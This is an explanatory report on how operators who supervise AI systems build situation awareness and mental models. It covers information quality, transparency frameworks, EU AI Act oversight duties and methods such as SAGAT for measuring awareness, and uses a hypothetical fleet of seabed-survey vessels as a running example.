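# Situation Awareness and Mental Models in Operators of AI Systems: How Information Quality Affects Understanding and Prediction

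## Situation awareness, mental models and information quality

An operator supervises an AI system while it works and can correct, stop or overrule it. To step in at the right moment, the operator has to know what the system is doing and roughly what it will do next. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, describe this knowledge with two terms. Situation awareness (SA) is knowing what is happening now, what it means and what will happen next. A mental model is a person's lasting set of beliefs about how a system works, what it can do and when it fails. Both depend on the information the operator receives, and information quality is how well that information suits the person who must use it.

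Much of the early research on SA, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, was about fighter pilots. Researchers have since applied the idea to air traffic control, health care, emergency management and, more recently, the supervision of AI.

### Three levels of awareness

The human-factors engineer Mica Endsley defined situation awareness (SA) in 1988 as a state with three levels. Level 1 is perception of the things around a person that matter to the task. Level 2 is comprehension of what they mean for the person's goals, and level 3 is projection of what they will do in the near future.

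Endsley and Jones (1997), in *Situation Awareness Information Dominance & Information Warfare*, illustrate all three levels of situation awareness with a fighter pilot. The pilot sees several aircraft and recognises them from a few key cues as enemy fighters approaching in a particular arrangement (level 1). The arrangement matches a formation the pilot has learned, so the pilot understands the separate contacts as a single formation (level 2). The pilot then uses the formation, and the position and heading of their own aircraft, to predict how the attack is likely to come (level 3) and choose a suitable evasive manoeuvre. A novice may see the same aircraft but not recognise the formation, and extra contacts on the radar screen would not help.

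The levels build on one another, but not always in strict order. An expert who knows an aircraft type can assume it is behaving as usual when the sensors supply no data, and can project its future state from incomplete information. The same assumptions can lead the expert to hold a wrong judgement with confidence.

Situation awareness (SA) is a state of knowledge. *A Situation Awareness Perspective on Human-AI Interaction* (2022) follows Endsley in distinguishing it from situation assessment, the process of reaching that state, and from the decision that follows. Someone with perfect SA can still make a bad decision, for example because of poor training. Still, the US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where SA predicted performance, though this count doesn't give the proportion of studies in which it did.

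In 2006, Stanton and colleagues proposed a rival account, distributed SA, which places awareness in the whole network of people and devices. In this account, no single person needs to understand the whole situation as long as each person or device gets the right information in time. This describes a well-run cockpit or control room quite well, but Endsley's narrower idea of SA as what one person knows is more useful for an operator who may have to take over alone.

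### How SA and mental models feed each other

Situation awareness (SA) can go out of date in minutes, while a mental model lasts from one shift to the next. MITRE (2021), a US research organisation, lists what a pilot must know: the state of the aircraft, the environment, and relationships between them, such as the link between thunderstorms and turbulence. MITRE counts all of this as SA, but that link holds on every flight, and beliefs of that kind make up a mental model.

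In a hypothetical case, an operator ashore supervises four autonomous vessels that survey the seabed. The operator's knowledge that vessel 3 has slowed to 2 knots is SA, while the belief that these vessels slow down when the sonar loses the bottom is part of a mental model. That belief leads the operator to check the sonar reading, attribute the slowdown to a weak return, and expect the vessel to speed up again over shallower ground. The mental model thus contributes to all three levels of SA, and the projection comes almost entirely from it.

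Observations can also correct the operator's mental model. If the sonar return turns out to be strong, the belief was wrong in this instance, and the operator has a reason to look for another cause and amend the model. In a chapter of *Mental Models* (1983), Donald Norman described how people keep modifying a model through use until it gives workable results. The model need not be technically accurate, and usually is not. Norman also found that people's models are incomplete, that people forget the details, and that they have little ability to "run" a model in their heads to see what follows.

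Endsley and Jones use the air war in Vietnam to illustrate the danger of lacking a mental model. Most of the pilots lost there were lost in their first ten missions, and on this reading they had not yet built up the patterns that allow rapid assessment. The US Air Force responded with exercises such as Red Flag, which give crews that experience in training. The loss figures fit this explanation, but they would look much the same if weaker pilots tended to die early.

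Unexpected information also does not reliably correct an operator's mental model. People process information faster when it matches their expectations and make more errors when it does not, so an operator may misinterpret the information that should have changed their mind. The problem is worse with AI. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system built by machine learning has no legible rules to study, so users have to infer the system's limits from experience. Endsley cites Druce and colleagues, who found that people readily form highly inaccurate models of AI systems and that these models strongly resist correction.

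An accurate mental model can also become outdated. Developers may update a learning system daily, weekly or monthly, so training an operator once is not enough (slides hosted by the National Academies, 2019). The model can also become outdated when people and machines trade tasks during the work. The division of tasks used to be fixed, so operators could learn it in advance. They now need to track it actively as part of SA (National Academies, 2022). Anything that can change between shifts therefore belongs on the display as well as in the training course.

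### The outside situation and the AI system

As the survey vessels show, an operator has to be aware of both the AI system and the world in which it works. In *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)*, Sanneman and Shah (2022) treat awareness of the AI's behaviour as a subset of overall SA and apply the three levels of SA to it: what the system did, why it did so, and what it will do next or would do in a similar case.

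| Level | The outside situation | The AI system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Perception | A fishing boat is crossing ahead of vessel 3 | Vessel 3 has slowed to 2 knots |
| 2. Comprehension | The boat is trawling at 3 knots with a net 300 metres astern | The planner is giving way to the boat and has not detected the net |
| 3. Projection | The net will block the survey line for about three minutes after the boat clears it | Vessel 3 will speed up as soon as the boat clears the line |

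Neither column is alarming when read alone. Together they mean that the vessel is about to run into the net.

Pilots can lose track of what the automation is doing even when they know they are on approach to an airport. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed during its approach to Strasbourg. Slides by SA Technologies, Endsley's firm, list as a possible cause that the crew entered a descent of 3,300 feet per minute when they meant an angle of 3.3 degrees. They would have entered the right digits while the automation was set to descent rate instead of angle. At a ground speed of 145 knots, a 3.3-degree path loses about 850 feet per minute, so the aircraft would have descended nearly four times as fast as intended.

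Endsley's later work adds a third object of awareness, which is how work is divided between person and machine. In the vessel example, this would include knowing whether the planner or the operator is responsible for avoiding nets.

### What makes information good

Storing data in a technical system does not by itself make anyone aware of it. Endsley and Jones describe how information passes from the world to sensors and software, then to the display, and finally to the person, and how some of it can be lost at each step. To find where the losses occur, a designer needs a vocabulary for what can be wrong with information, and the most useful starting point comes from business databases.

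Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, defined good data as data that are fit for use by the people who use them. Earlier researchers had mostly chosen the dimensions of data quality by intuition, or occasionally derived them from theory, but Wang and Strong asked users. They first asked 25 people working in industry and 112 business students with work experience to name every attribute of data quality they could think of beyond four obvious ones (timeliness, accuracy, availability and interpretability). The participants then read a list of 32 prompts and added more. In total they named 179 attributes, including pedigree, volatility and aestheticism.

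A second questionnaire, with 118 attributes, went to 1,500 business-school alumni, of whom 355 sent usable replies. They rated each attribute from 1 (extremely important) to 9 (not important). Accuracy came first with a mean of 1.77, just ahead of correctness at 1.82. Wang and Strong then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups items which respondents rate alike, to reduce the attributes to 20 dimensions. Eighteen further people sorted these onto piles of cards. Five dimensions fell out because the sorters could not agree where they belonged and the alumni had not rated them highly. Twelve more people sorted the remaining 15 into four labelled groups, and 81 percent of their placements matched the expected group:

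- Intrinsic quality: accuracy, objectivity, believability and reputation.
- Contextual quality, which depends on the task: relevancy, timeliness, completeness, appropriate amount and added value.
- Representational quality: interpretability, ease of understanding, and concise and consistent presentation.
- Accessibility: ease of access, and security of access.

The study shows what users of business records consider important, but it doesn't show what improves an operator's performance. The researchers also started with the four groups as a preliminary framework, so the sorting mostly confirmed their existing idea. Traceability, one of the discarded dimensions, is worth reconsidering when the information comes from an AI system. Endsley lists the source of information among the main cues people use to decide how far to believe it, and notes that a fluent answer from a chatbot can hide that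 cue.

As a checklist, though, the framework helps people find faults they would miss by checking accuracy alone. Managers at one investment firm believed their data were perfect because the values were correct. Their users disagreed, because some data arrived too late for their tasks, they could not judge the sources, and figures were not labelled as dollars or yen, thousands or millions. The missing units are much the same fault as the one suspected at Strasbourg.

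Four of the dimensions matter most to an operator, and each can be tied to the level of SA that it most directly limits.

| Dimension | Group in Wang and Strong | SA level | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: agreement between what the display shows and what is the case | Intrinsic | 1 | The chart shows vessel 3 at 200 metres from its true position |
| Relevance: whether an item could change what the operator believes or does | Contextual | 1 | Forty routine messages surround the one about a lost sonar |
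| Interpretability: how well the operator can draw correct conclusions from the display | Representational | 2 | "Mode 4" appears, and the operator does not know that it means giving way |
| Timeliness: whether information arrives while the operator can still use it | Contextual | 3 | Notice of a turn arrives after the turn |

Relevance belongs at level 1 because every irrelevant item uses up attention, which *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) identifies, along with working memory, as a critical limit on SA. Timeliness depends on the task, whereas currency is simply the age of the information. A position that is 30 seconds old is good enough for charting the day's progress but may be useless for avoiding a collision.

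This mapping is a working assumption that neither Endsley nor Wang and Strong tested. Errors also carry over between levels, so a wrong position at level 1 will make the projection wrong too. An experimenter could test the mapping by degrading one dimension of information quality at a time and questioning operators about each level, for instance with SAGAT, which freezes a simulation and hides the displays while operators answer. If late information impaired perception as much as projection, the last row of the table would have to change.

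### The out-of-the-loop problem

Good information helps only if the operator attends to it. An operator who watches a machine do a job instead of doing it tends to notice failures late, and then needs extra time to work out what is happening before taking over. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley attributes the underlying loss of SA to poor displays, to complacency and lapses in vigilance, and to lower mental engagement when a person only monitors. In a review of major air carriers from 1972 to 2013, Gawron counted 26 accidents in which pilots had serious trouble understanding the automation and interacting with it correctly.

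In *From Here to Autonomy*, Endsley (2017) concluded from three decades of such research that the more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take control when they need to. She called this the automation conundrum.

The conundrum makes one claim about the amount of automation and another about its reliability, and the evidence for them differs. A meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens, Manzey and Li, summarised in slides for the National Academies, supports the first claim. It found that SA falls as the degree of automation rises, even while the automation is working well. The second claim has a plausible mechanism, since operators have little reason to watch a machine that rarely fails and few failures to learn from. *A Model of Human Autonomy Interaction* (Endsley, 2018)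 shows how quickly these chances to learn can decline. Google's self-driving cars, later Waymo's, covered 1,244 miles per disengagement in 2015 and 5,596 in 2017. A test driver who covered the same distance in both years would have met less than a quarter as many disengagements in 2017.

None of this makes an unreliable system preferable. Suppose the planner on the survey vessels fails 100 times a year and the operator misses 5 of the failures. An improved planner fails only 10 times a year, but the operator has mostly stopped looking and misses 4. Missed failures fall from 5 to 4, a far smaller improvement than a buyer would expect from a tenfold gain in reliability. An engineer who tested the planner without its operator would not discover this.

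Automation can also improve awareness. Endsley notes that a driver using an autopilot has more freedom to look around, and may have better SA at some moments and worse SA at others. In a survey of Tesla drivers by Nordhoff and colleagues (2023), 46 percent believed that the autopilot improved their SA, while 45 percent reported that they had become more complacent. People are poor judges of their own SA, so drivers may not notice when they need to pay closer attention.

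## Deciding what the operator needs to know

A survey vessel can send ashore its position, speed, battery charge, sonar returns and motor temperatures, along with every object its cameras detect and every route its planner rejects. No operator could follow all of that for four vessels, so a designer has to choose what to show. To judge which items are relevant, the designer needs to know what the operator has to decide. Sanneman and Shah warn that showing irrelevant information can confuse people, add to their workload and make the human and the AI perform worse together.

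### Goal-directed task analysis

Endsley's method for working out what a person needs to know is called goal-directed task analysis. It has three steps:

1. Name the major goals of the person's job and divide them into sub-goals.
2. List the decisions the person must make to reach each sub-goal.
3. For each decision, write down what the person has to perceive, comprehend and project.

The operator ashore has to deliver a usable map of the seabed without hurting anyone or losing a vessel. That goal divides into keeping the vessels clear of boats and fishing gear, collecting good sonar data, and bringing each vessel home with some charge in reserve. To keep that reserve, the operator has to decide when a vessel must stop surveying and turn back.

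Suppose vessel 2 has 60 kWh left and is 24 km from harbour, on a survey line that runs another 6 km directly away from it. The vessel uses 1.5 kWh per kilometre, and the company wants it to arrive with at least 10 kWh. If it turns back now, it will use 36 kWh and arrive with 24. If it finishes the line first, it will travel 36 km, use 54 kWh and arrive with only 6. Each extra kilometre outward uses 3 kWh, counting the return, and the vessel has 14 kWh to spare. It can go on for about 4.7 km, so at 7 km/h the operator has 40 minutes before it must turn back.

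A display that shows only "60 kWh" leaves all this arithmetic to the operator, who has three other vessels to watch. Sanneman and Shah point out that getting from level 2 to level 3 often takes calculations that people can't do by hand in the time available. In such cases the system should show the projection, which here is the latest time to turn back.

The same analysis of the other two sub-goals completes the table.

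| Decision | Perceive (level 1) | Comprehend (level 2) | Project (level 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should I take over steering from the planner? | Nearby boats and gear, the vessel's speed and heading, the objects the planner has detected | Which hazards the planner is avoiding and which it has missed | How close the vessel will pass to each hazard, and the time left to act |
| Should the vessel repeat this survey line? | Strength of the sonar return, gaps in coverage | Whether the gaps are too large for the client, and what caused them | Whether a second run would be better, and how long it would take |
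| When must the vessel turn for home? | Charge left, distance to harbour | Energy needed for the trip, given wind and current | Charge on arrival, latest time to turn back |

The table omits motor temperature because it would not directly change any of these decisions. If a hot motor slows the vessel or drains the battery, the operator will see that in the speed and the charge. A maintenance engineer needs the temperature, and so needs a different table. Sanneman and Shah make the same point with a rover that searches another planet for water. An engineer monitors the rover's health and a scientist monitors its research. Both need to know which scientific tasks the rover has planned, but otherwise each sees only what their work requires.

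The level 2 column is the hardest to fill in, because a designer could keep explaining a machine's behaviour indefinitely. Sanneman and Shah draw here on Tim Miller's argument that people who ask for an explanation usually have an alternative in mind. An operator who asks why vessel 3 slowed down may want to know why it did not steer around the boat. Designers can collect the questions operators ask and make sure the display answers the common ones.

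The method's main weakness is that it covers only the decisions somebody thought of. Reviewing past incidents and near misses will turn up some of the others. The analyst should also repeat the exercise when an update changes what the planner can do, since the operator's decisions may change too.

### What a system should show about itself

Goal-directed task analysis starts from the person's job. Several researchers have instead listed what a machine should show about itself, and a designer can check the table against their lists to look for gaps.

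The best-known model of what an operator needs to know is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen, Procci and colleagues developed at the US Army Research Laboratory (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). At level 1, the operator sees the system's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning and the constraints it takes into account. Level 3 adds the outcomes it predicts, how likely they are, and how uncertain the prediction is.

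Although the levels mirror Endsley's, Chen and colleagues don't think a display always needs all three. When time is short, an operator may be able to decide from the proposed action and its expected outcome alone, such as "turning to port, will clear the boat by 200 metres" for vessel 3. This saves reading time, but the prediction is only as good as the planner's data about the scene. If the planner has missed the net, it will predict a clear passage, and the operator will have no reason to doubt it unless the display also shows which objects the planner took into account.

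Lyons (2013), in *Being Transparent about Transparency*, offered a broader model for robots. Four of its parts concern what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings:

- The intentional model covers what the robot is for and how it generally behaves towards people, including whether it might ever override an instruction.
- The task model covers its current goal, its progress, its errors and what it can do in the present conditions.
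- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions.
- The environment model covers terrain, weather, threats and time limits.

Lyons illustrates the task model with a search-and-rescue robot that hovers in one spot for a long time. Hovering is normal if the robot is checking a victim for signs of life, but if it is supposed to be flying back to base, something has probably gone wrong. The operator can't tell which of these is happening from the robot's movements alone.

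Lyons also wanted robots to convey the information they have about the people they work with. A teamwork model covers who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the robot currently has. A human-state model covers signs that the person is tired, overloaded or distressed.

Sanneman and Shah's framework is closer to SAT. Its levels cover what a system did, why it did it, and what it will do or would do in other circumstances. They moved the system's goals from SAT's level 1 to level 2 because goals help to explain actions. They also added counterfactuals to level 3, such as what the planner would do if the operator banned it from turning to port. Because many systems now rely on machine learning, they included the input features that most affected a result and how sensitive the result is to changes in them.

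| Information | SAT | Human-robot transparency | SAFE-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system is doing | Level 1 | Task model | Level 1 |
| Its current goal | Level 1 | Task model | Level 2 |
| Why it chose this action | Level 2 | Analytical model | Level 2 |
| What it will do next | Level 1 for proposed actions, level 3 for their predicted outcomes | No separate heading | Level 3 |
| What it would do in other conditions | No separate heading | Partly in the task and environment models | Level 3 |
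| Who is responsible for what | No separate heading | Teamwork model | No separate heading |

The National Academies compared a larger set of these lists and found general agreement that people need to know a system's state, goals, plans and progress. Some researchers, including Endsley, would also show the raw data the system is using, so that people can notice what the system has left out. This would help the vessel operator spot the missing net. The National Academies concluded that nobody yet knows which items are most valuable for which kinds of task.

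Whether a goal counts as SAT level 1 or level 2 makes no difference to an operator who can see it on the screen, but it matters when researchers compare experiments. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, cite an earlier review which found that experimenters had put different information under the same level, which may partly explain why their results disagreed.

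Operators can learn some of the information on these lists in training instead of reading it on the screen. Lyons suggested using training to teach what a robot is for and how it makes decisions. Researchers disagree about how much operators can learn this way. According to the National Academies, some argue that operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to review an AI system's performance as it works, so they must learn about it in training, briefings and debriefings. Others reply that this knowledge will go out of date if the system keeps learning, so they want more of it on the display. Operators of the survey vessels could learn in training how much energy a vessel uses per kilometre in calm water, but not how the current on a given day will affect that figure.

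### Testing whether the information is sufficient

Since operators combine what they see with what they already know, a designer has to check the two together. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, gave a formal way of doing so. They describe an operator's knowledge as the result of three steps. If *l* is everything the operator can see at a given moment, the operator's knowledge is

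*d*(*a*(*f*(*l*)))

Here *f* picks out the facts on the display, and *a* adds conclusions that people draw automatically, such as which of two numbers is larger. Then *d* applies the rules in the operator's mental model, such as "don't land unless the wheels are locked down". Moses and Shamo let the operator apply these rules only once, without using the conclusions to draw further ones, because people have little time or capacity for long chains of reasoning while controlling a machine.

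This knowledge must be sound, meaning that everything the operator concludes is true, and adequate, meaning that the operator recognises every unacceptable state of the system. When both conditions hold, the operator detects every problem without false alarms.

Moses and Shamo describe a designer who tries to save money by fitting an aircraft with a single "wheels up" light. When the light is off, the pilot correctly concludes that the wheels are not up. But they may still be on their way down, and the aircraft must not land until they have locked. The pilot's knowledge is sound but inadequate. More training would not help, because the light is off whether the wheels are still moving or already locked.

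The same reasoning applies to any display. If an acceptable state and an unacceptable one look the same to the operator, the operator will misjudge one of them.

Moses and Shamo also analysed the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six people between June 1985 and January 1987. In two of the accidents, the operator went back to change the treatment values and finished so quickly that the machine did not register the change. The screen showed the new values and indicated that the machine was ready to treat, but the machine delivered a dose based on the old values. The operator's knowledge was unsound as well as inadequate, since they believed the machine was ready when it was not. Moses and Shamo proposed showing the operator whether the machine had processed the new values.

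The display for vessel 3 can fail in a similar way. Suppose it reads "giving way to fishing boat, 2 knots" whether or not the planner has detected the net. A list of detected objects would distinguish the two cases, because it would show either "boat, net" or just "boat". To conclude from the shorter list that the planner has missed the net, the operator must also know that the boat is trawling and that trawlers tow nets. The designer could put the first fact on the display and teach the second in training.

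A designer can therefore check whether the screen would look different from normal in each state that calls for intervention. If it would look the same, the display has to change. If it would look different but operators don't understand what the difference means, training or a clearer display might help.

Almost no real display would pass this test if it were applied literally, because a sensor that fails without warning can look just like one that works. The designer therefore has to judge how likely each such confusion is and how much harm it could do. A display must pass the test to be adequate, but it may still fail in use, because the model assumes that operators notice and understand everything on the screen at once.

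### Approving, supervising and monitoring

The decisions in the task analysis depend on the operator's role. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments on transparency and sorted them by what the participants had to do. In six experiments the participants responded to proposals, in five they supervised a system and stepped in when necessary, and in six they only monitored it.

The people who responded to proposals had to judge a plan before it took effect. In one experiment, airline pilots checked the alternative landing sites that a computer recommended for aircraft unable to reach their destination. In another, participants compared the travel time, search time and fuel use of two plans for sending an unmanned vehicle to search an area. An operator in this role needs to know which constraints the plan must meet, what the computer took into account, what the alternatives are and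 how long the proposal will remain valid. If the planner proposes a route around the trawler, the operator can check whether the planner's list of obstacles includes the net before approving the route.

Supervisors may receive no proposal that prompts them to act. In one experiment, licensed nuclear operators watched an automated system run a plant and had to intervene when it was interrupted. In others, participants steered drones away from hazards. Supervisors need to notice when the system departs from its plan, and to know how much time they have and what condition the system will be in when they take over. For vessel 3, the distance to the net and the seconds remaining matter more than a comparison of possible routes.

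In the monitoring experiments, participants watched a self-driving vehicle, or followed a robotic member of an infantry squad on video while looking out for threats. They never had to take over. People in this position mostly need to know what the system will do next so that they can plan their own actions. A harbour master following the survey vessels needs their intended tracks to warn other boats, but has little need to know why the planner chose them.

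These differences are inferences from the tasks. The experiments compared displays with more and less information within a single task, and did not test whether people in different roles need different items. Still, it makes sense to analyze each role separately, even when one person fills more than one. The vessel operator, for example, may approve the day's survey plan at 8 a.m. and supervise for the rest of the shift.

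### What the EU AI Act requires

For AI systems that the European Union classifies as high-risk, its AI Act turns part of this design work into a legal duty. The current wording, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that the people who oversee such a system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

- understand its capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
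- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output automatically or too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a halt in a safe state.

The list covers much of what an operator needs. Understanding a system's limitations requires a mental model, while monitoring it and interpreting its output correspond roughly to perception and comprehension. Projection is covered least well, because Article 14 doesn't explicitly require overseers to be able to predict what the system will do next, although nobody can recognise unexpected performance without some expectation. A designer who worked only from the legal text could leave out the whole right-hand column of the vessel table. The article also gives no measure of how well a person must understand the system.

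Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, objects that the article concentrates on the relationship between one person and one machine. Banks argues that people oversee AI well partly because they can consult colleagues and the system's developers, and that a machine that seems certain may discourage them from asking. Banks bases this on sociology and doesn't test it on operators, but acting on it would take little effort. For the survey vessels, the display could include the trawler's radio channel and the number of an engineer who knows the planner.

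Article 14 does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU product-safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

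## Testing whether the operator understands and can predict the system

The task analysis for the survey vessels can serve as the outline of a test. Each cell of its table describes something the operator must perceive, comprehend or project, and a tester can turn most of them into questions with a right answer. It's best to write these questions and set the pass mark before anyone designs the display, because a designer who has already built one will tend to ask about whatever it shows.

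In *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing*, Green, Armstrong and Mantua (2023) give similar advice to testers of military equipment. If a system is meant to improve SA, its requirements should state which levels of SA it will improve and how, and testers should compare it with the system it replaces. They also warn against inferring good SA from good performance. An operator who watches four vessels finish their lines without incident may not have understood what the vessels were doing. For the survey company, a requirement might be that operators answer correctly at least 80 percent of the time when asked what a vessel will do next and how long they have to act.

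### Freezing the simulation

SAGAT, the test that Endsley introduced in 1988, has four steps:

1. The tester stops a simulation at a moment the operator can't foresee.
2. The tester blanks the displays.
3. The operator answers questions at all three levels of SA.
4. The tester marks the answers against the true state of the simulation, or against the answers of experts who know the whole situation.

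Suppose the tester freezes the vessel simulation just after vessel 3 has slowed down for the trawler. Some of the questions might be:

| Level | Question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How fast is vessel 3 moving? | 2 knots (accept 1.5 to 2.5) |
| 1 | Which vessel is closest to another boat? | Vessel 3 |
| 2 | Why did vessel 3 slow down? | To give way to the boat |
| 2 | Name any hazards near vessel 3 that the planner has not detected. | The net |
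| 3 | If nobody steps in, what will vessel 3 do when the boat has cleared its line? | Speed up and continue along the line |
| 3 | In how many minutes must vessel 2 turn for home? | 40 (accept 35 to 45) |

According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, which draws on Endsley, the questions should be relevant, clear, and easy to mark as right or wrong, and should not ask for opinions. "Has the planner detected the net?" meets these conditions, but it tells the operator that there is a net. The wording in the table avoids this.

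Suppose 12 operators use the current display, 12 others use a new draft, and each answers four questions per level at this freeze. That gives 48 answers per level for each display.

| | Current display | New draft |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 42 right (88%) | 43 right (90%) |
| Level 2 | 24 right (50%) | 36 right (75%) |
| Level 3 | 22 right (46%) | 24 right (50%) |
| All levels | 88 of 144 (61%) | 103 of 144 (72%) |

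The separate rows show that operators understand the situation much better than before but can hardly predict any better, although the total suggests a general improvement. The draft is far below the 80 percent the company asked for. The designer should next look at the level 3 questions one by one. If most operators got the turning time wrong, the display probably needs to show it.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 systematic reviews of SA measures and collected the recommended procedure for SAGAT. Operators need three to five practice trials. The first freeze should come no earlier than three minutes into the scenario, and later ones should come at random, three to six minutes apart. A scenario should have at least two or three freezes, each lasting no more than two minutes, with about 10 to 15 questions. Testers should not add up scores across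 levels or across freezes.

Researchers often depart from this procedure. In a flight-simulator experiment reported in *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, participants answered 38 questions over six freezes and turned to one side so that they could not see the instruments. But the freezes came at set points, after each part of the flight examination, so participants could have learned when to expect the questions. The freezes could also last up to five minutes. The researchers then added all the correct answers into one score, so they could not tell from it whether training had helped perception or projection.

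Even a well-run SAGAT session differs from a normal shift, because operators questioned every few minutes have good reason to stay alert. The results are therefore weak evidence of how aware an operator would be in the sixth hour of watching a planner that never seems to fail.

### Real-time probes, questionnaires and eye tracking

Testers can't freeze a real vessel, and some can't freeze their simulator. The best-known alternative to freezing is the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), in which the tester asks questions while the work continues. The operator receives a signal that a question is waiting, accepts it when ready, and answers with the displays still visible. The tester records how long a correct answer takes. Operators therefore get credit for knowing where to look, which seems fair when they have no need to memorise four battery levels.

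Operators can put off a SPAM question until they are less busy, so the method may miss the moments when their SA is worst. A slow answer can also mean that the operator was busy rather than poorly informed, and a question about vessel 2 may prompt the operator to check on it.

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is a questionnaire that operators usually fill in after the task. They rate how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention they had available, and how well they understood it. SART costs almost nothing and doesn't interrupt the task. But operators can't report something they never noticed, and a single rating at the end can't show when they lost track of the situation.

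Eye tracking records where operators look and for how long. It runs continuously without interrupting them with questions, but it requires calibration, is awkward for people who wear glasses, and works less reliably when the light varies. Its main limit is that it measures only perception, and an operator may look straight at "Mode 4" without knowing what it means. Moens and colleagues report that four of ten studies comparing eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation.

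| Method | What it disturbs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| SAGAT | Stops the task; questions may draw attention to things the operator had overlooked | Long quiet periods; how quickly the operator can look something up |
| SPAM | Adds a second task; questions may prompt the operator to check a display | Busy moments, if the operator postpones the question |
| SART | Nothing during the task | Anything the operator doesn't know they missed; changes over time |
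| Eye tracking | Little, apart from calibration and discomfort | Comprehension and projection |

For field tests, Green and colleagues suggest scoring the reports that soldiers already have to make about what they observe. Testers would count how many of the known facts the soldiers reported, how many reports were correct, and how long they took. Green and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has validated this method yet. It would be easy to try, though, with the vessel operator's log and handover notes.

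### How far to trust these measures

Endsley (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness*, compared SAGAT with SPAM and similar probes across 243 studies. Sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference in SA that the researchers had expected, was 94 percent for SAGAT, 73 percent for other real-time probes and 64 percent for SPAM. SPAM interfered with performance or workload in 6 of the 15 studies that examined this, and SAGAT in none of 11.

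The 94 percent figure covers only the 64 studies that used SAGAT as intended. Moens and colleagues report a sensitivity of 85.5 percent across all 152 SAGAT studies. This implies about 80 percent for the 88 studies that took shortcuts, so following the procedure seems to matter.

Two things weaken this evidence. Judging SAGAT's sensitivity requires assuming that the expected difference really existed, and journals are more likely to publish studies that found one. The evidence Moens and colleagues cite for SAGAT's validity also comes entirely from reviews by Endsley, who invented it, although these reviews cover more than 200 studies by many researchers. Moens and colleagues still recommend SAGAT as the best current measure, but they leave open whether a freeze changes the operator's SA, because evidence that it doesn't harm performance doesn't show that SA is unchanged. A tester who worries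 about this can compare answers at the first freeze, when no earlier questions could have influenced the operator.

Endsley also concluded that SAGAT and SPAM predict performance equally well. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, objected to the analysis behind this conclusion. Endsley gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations between SA and performance was significant, and averaged only the significant or nearly significant correlations. The typical paper had 24 participants and reported three correlations. If the true correlation is 0.29, a study of that size has about a 41 percent chance of finding it significant. The chance that at least one of three independent tests is significant is 1 − 0.59³, or about 79 percent, so most papers would get the full score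 even though most individual tests would not be significant.

Bakdash and colleagues then found an average of 0.29 across all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, compared with 0.46 after Endsley's filtering. They later extended the work to 678 effects from 77 papers (2021) and found an average of 0.26, with a plausible range for individual effects from −0.15 to 0.60. A correlation of 0.26 means that SA scores account for about 7 percent of the variation in performance. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), which pooled 87 studies, also found a moderate positive association.

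Situation awareness scores may correlate weakly with performance partly because unreliable scores can't correlate strongly with anything. In one study of nursing students, the internal consistency of SAGAT ranged from 0.37 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect. Performance also depends on skill, workload and luck, so designers should test both awareness and performance. Even if operators know that vessel 3 is about to hit a net, the tester should still check whether they stop it in time.

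The case against SART is stronger. Most studies found no significant correlation between SART and either SAGAT or SPAM. Endsley argues that SART measures people's confidence in their own SA, along with their workload. The lack of correlation alone doesn't prove this, because SAGAT could equally be the flawed measure. But SART scores rise with workload ratings, subjective SA ratings rise with confidence, and people may rate their SA more highly when a task has gone well. In one study that recorded both whether each answer was right and how sure the person was, SART scores were higher for more confident people and lower for more accurate ones. A SART score is therefore poor evidence that operators know what is happening, though it may help to identify those who wrongly think they do.

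### Testing the mental model

SAGAT measures what an operator knows at a particular moment. An operator could answer every question because the screen shows the planner's next move, yet not know what the planner would do in fog. To test the operator's mental model, the tester has to ask about other situations.

One way to test understanding is to ask operators to describe how the system works and when it fails. This quickly exposes false beliefs, such as that the planner can detect nets. But as Norman found, people have trouble using their mental models to work out what a system will do, so someone may describe the planner correctly and still predict its behaviour badly, while others may predict it well without being able to explain how.

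AI researchers more often test prediction directly. They call a system's predictability to a person its simulatability, because the person has to simulate the system mentally. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) describes two versions of the test. In forward simulation, the person receives an input and predicts the system's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the system's output, then predicts what the output would be after a stated change.

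In a forward test for the survey vessels, the operator could view a new scene, with a ferry approaching from starboard in poor visibility, and predict what the planner will do. In a counterfactual test, the operator could start from the moment when vessel 3 slowed for the trawler and say what the vessel would have done if the trawler had been at anchor.

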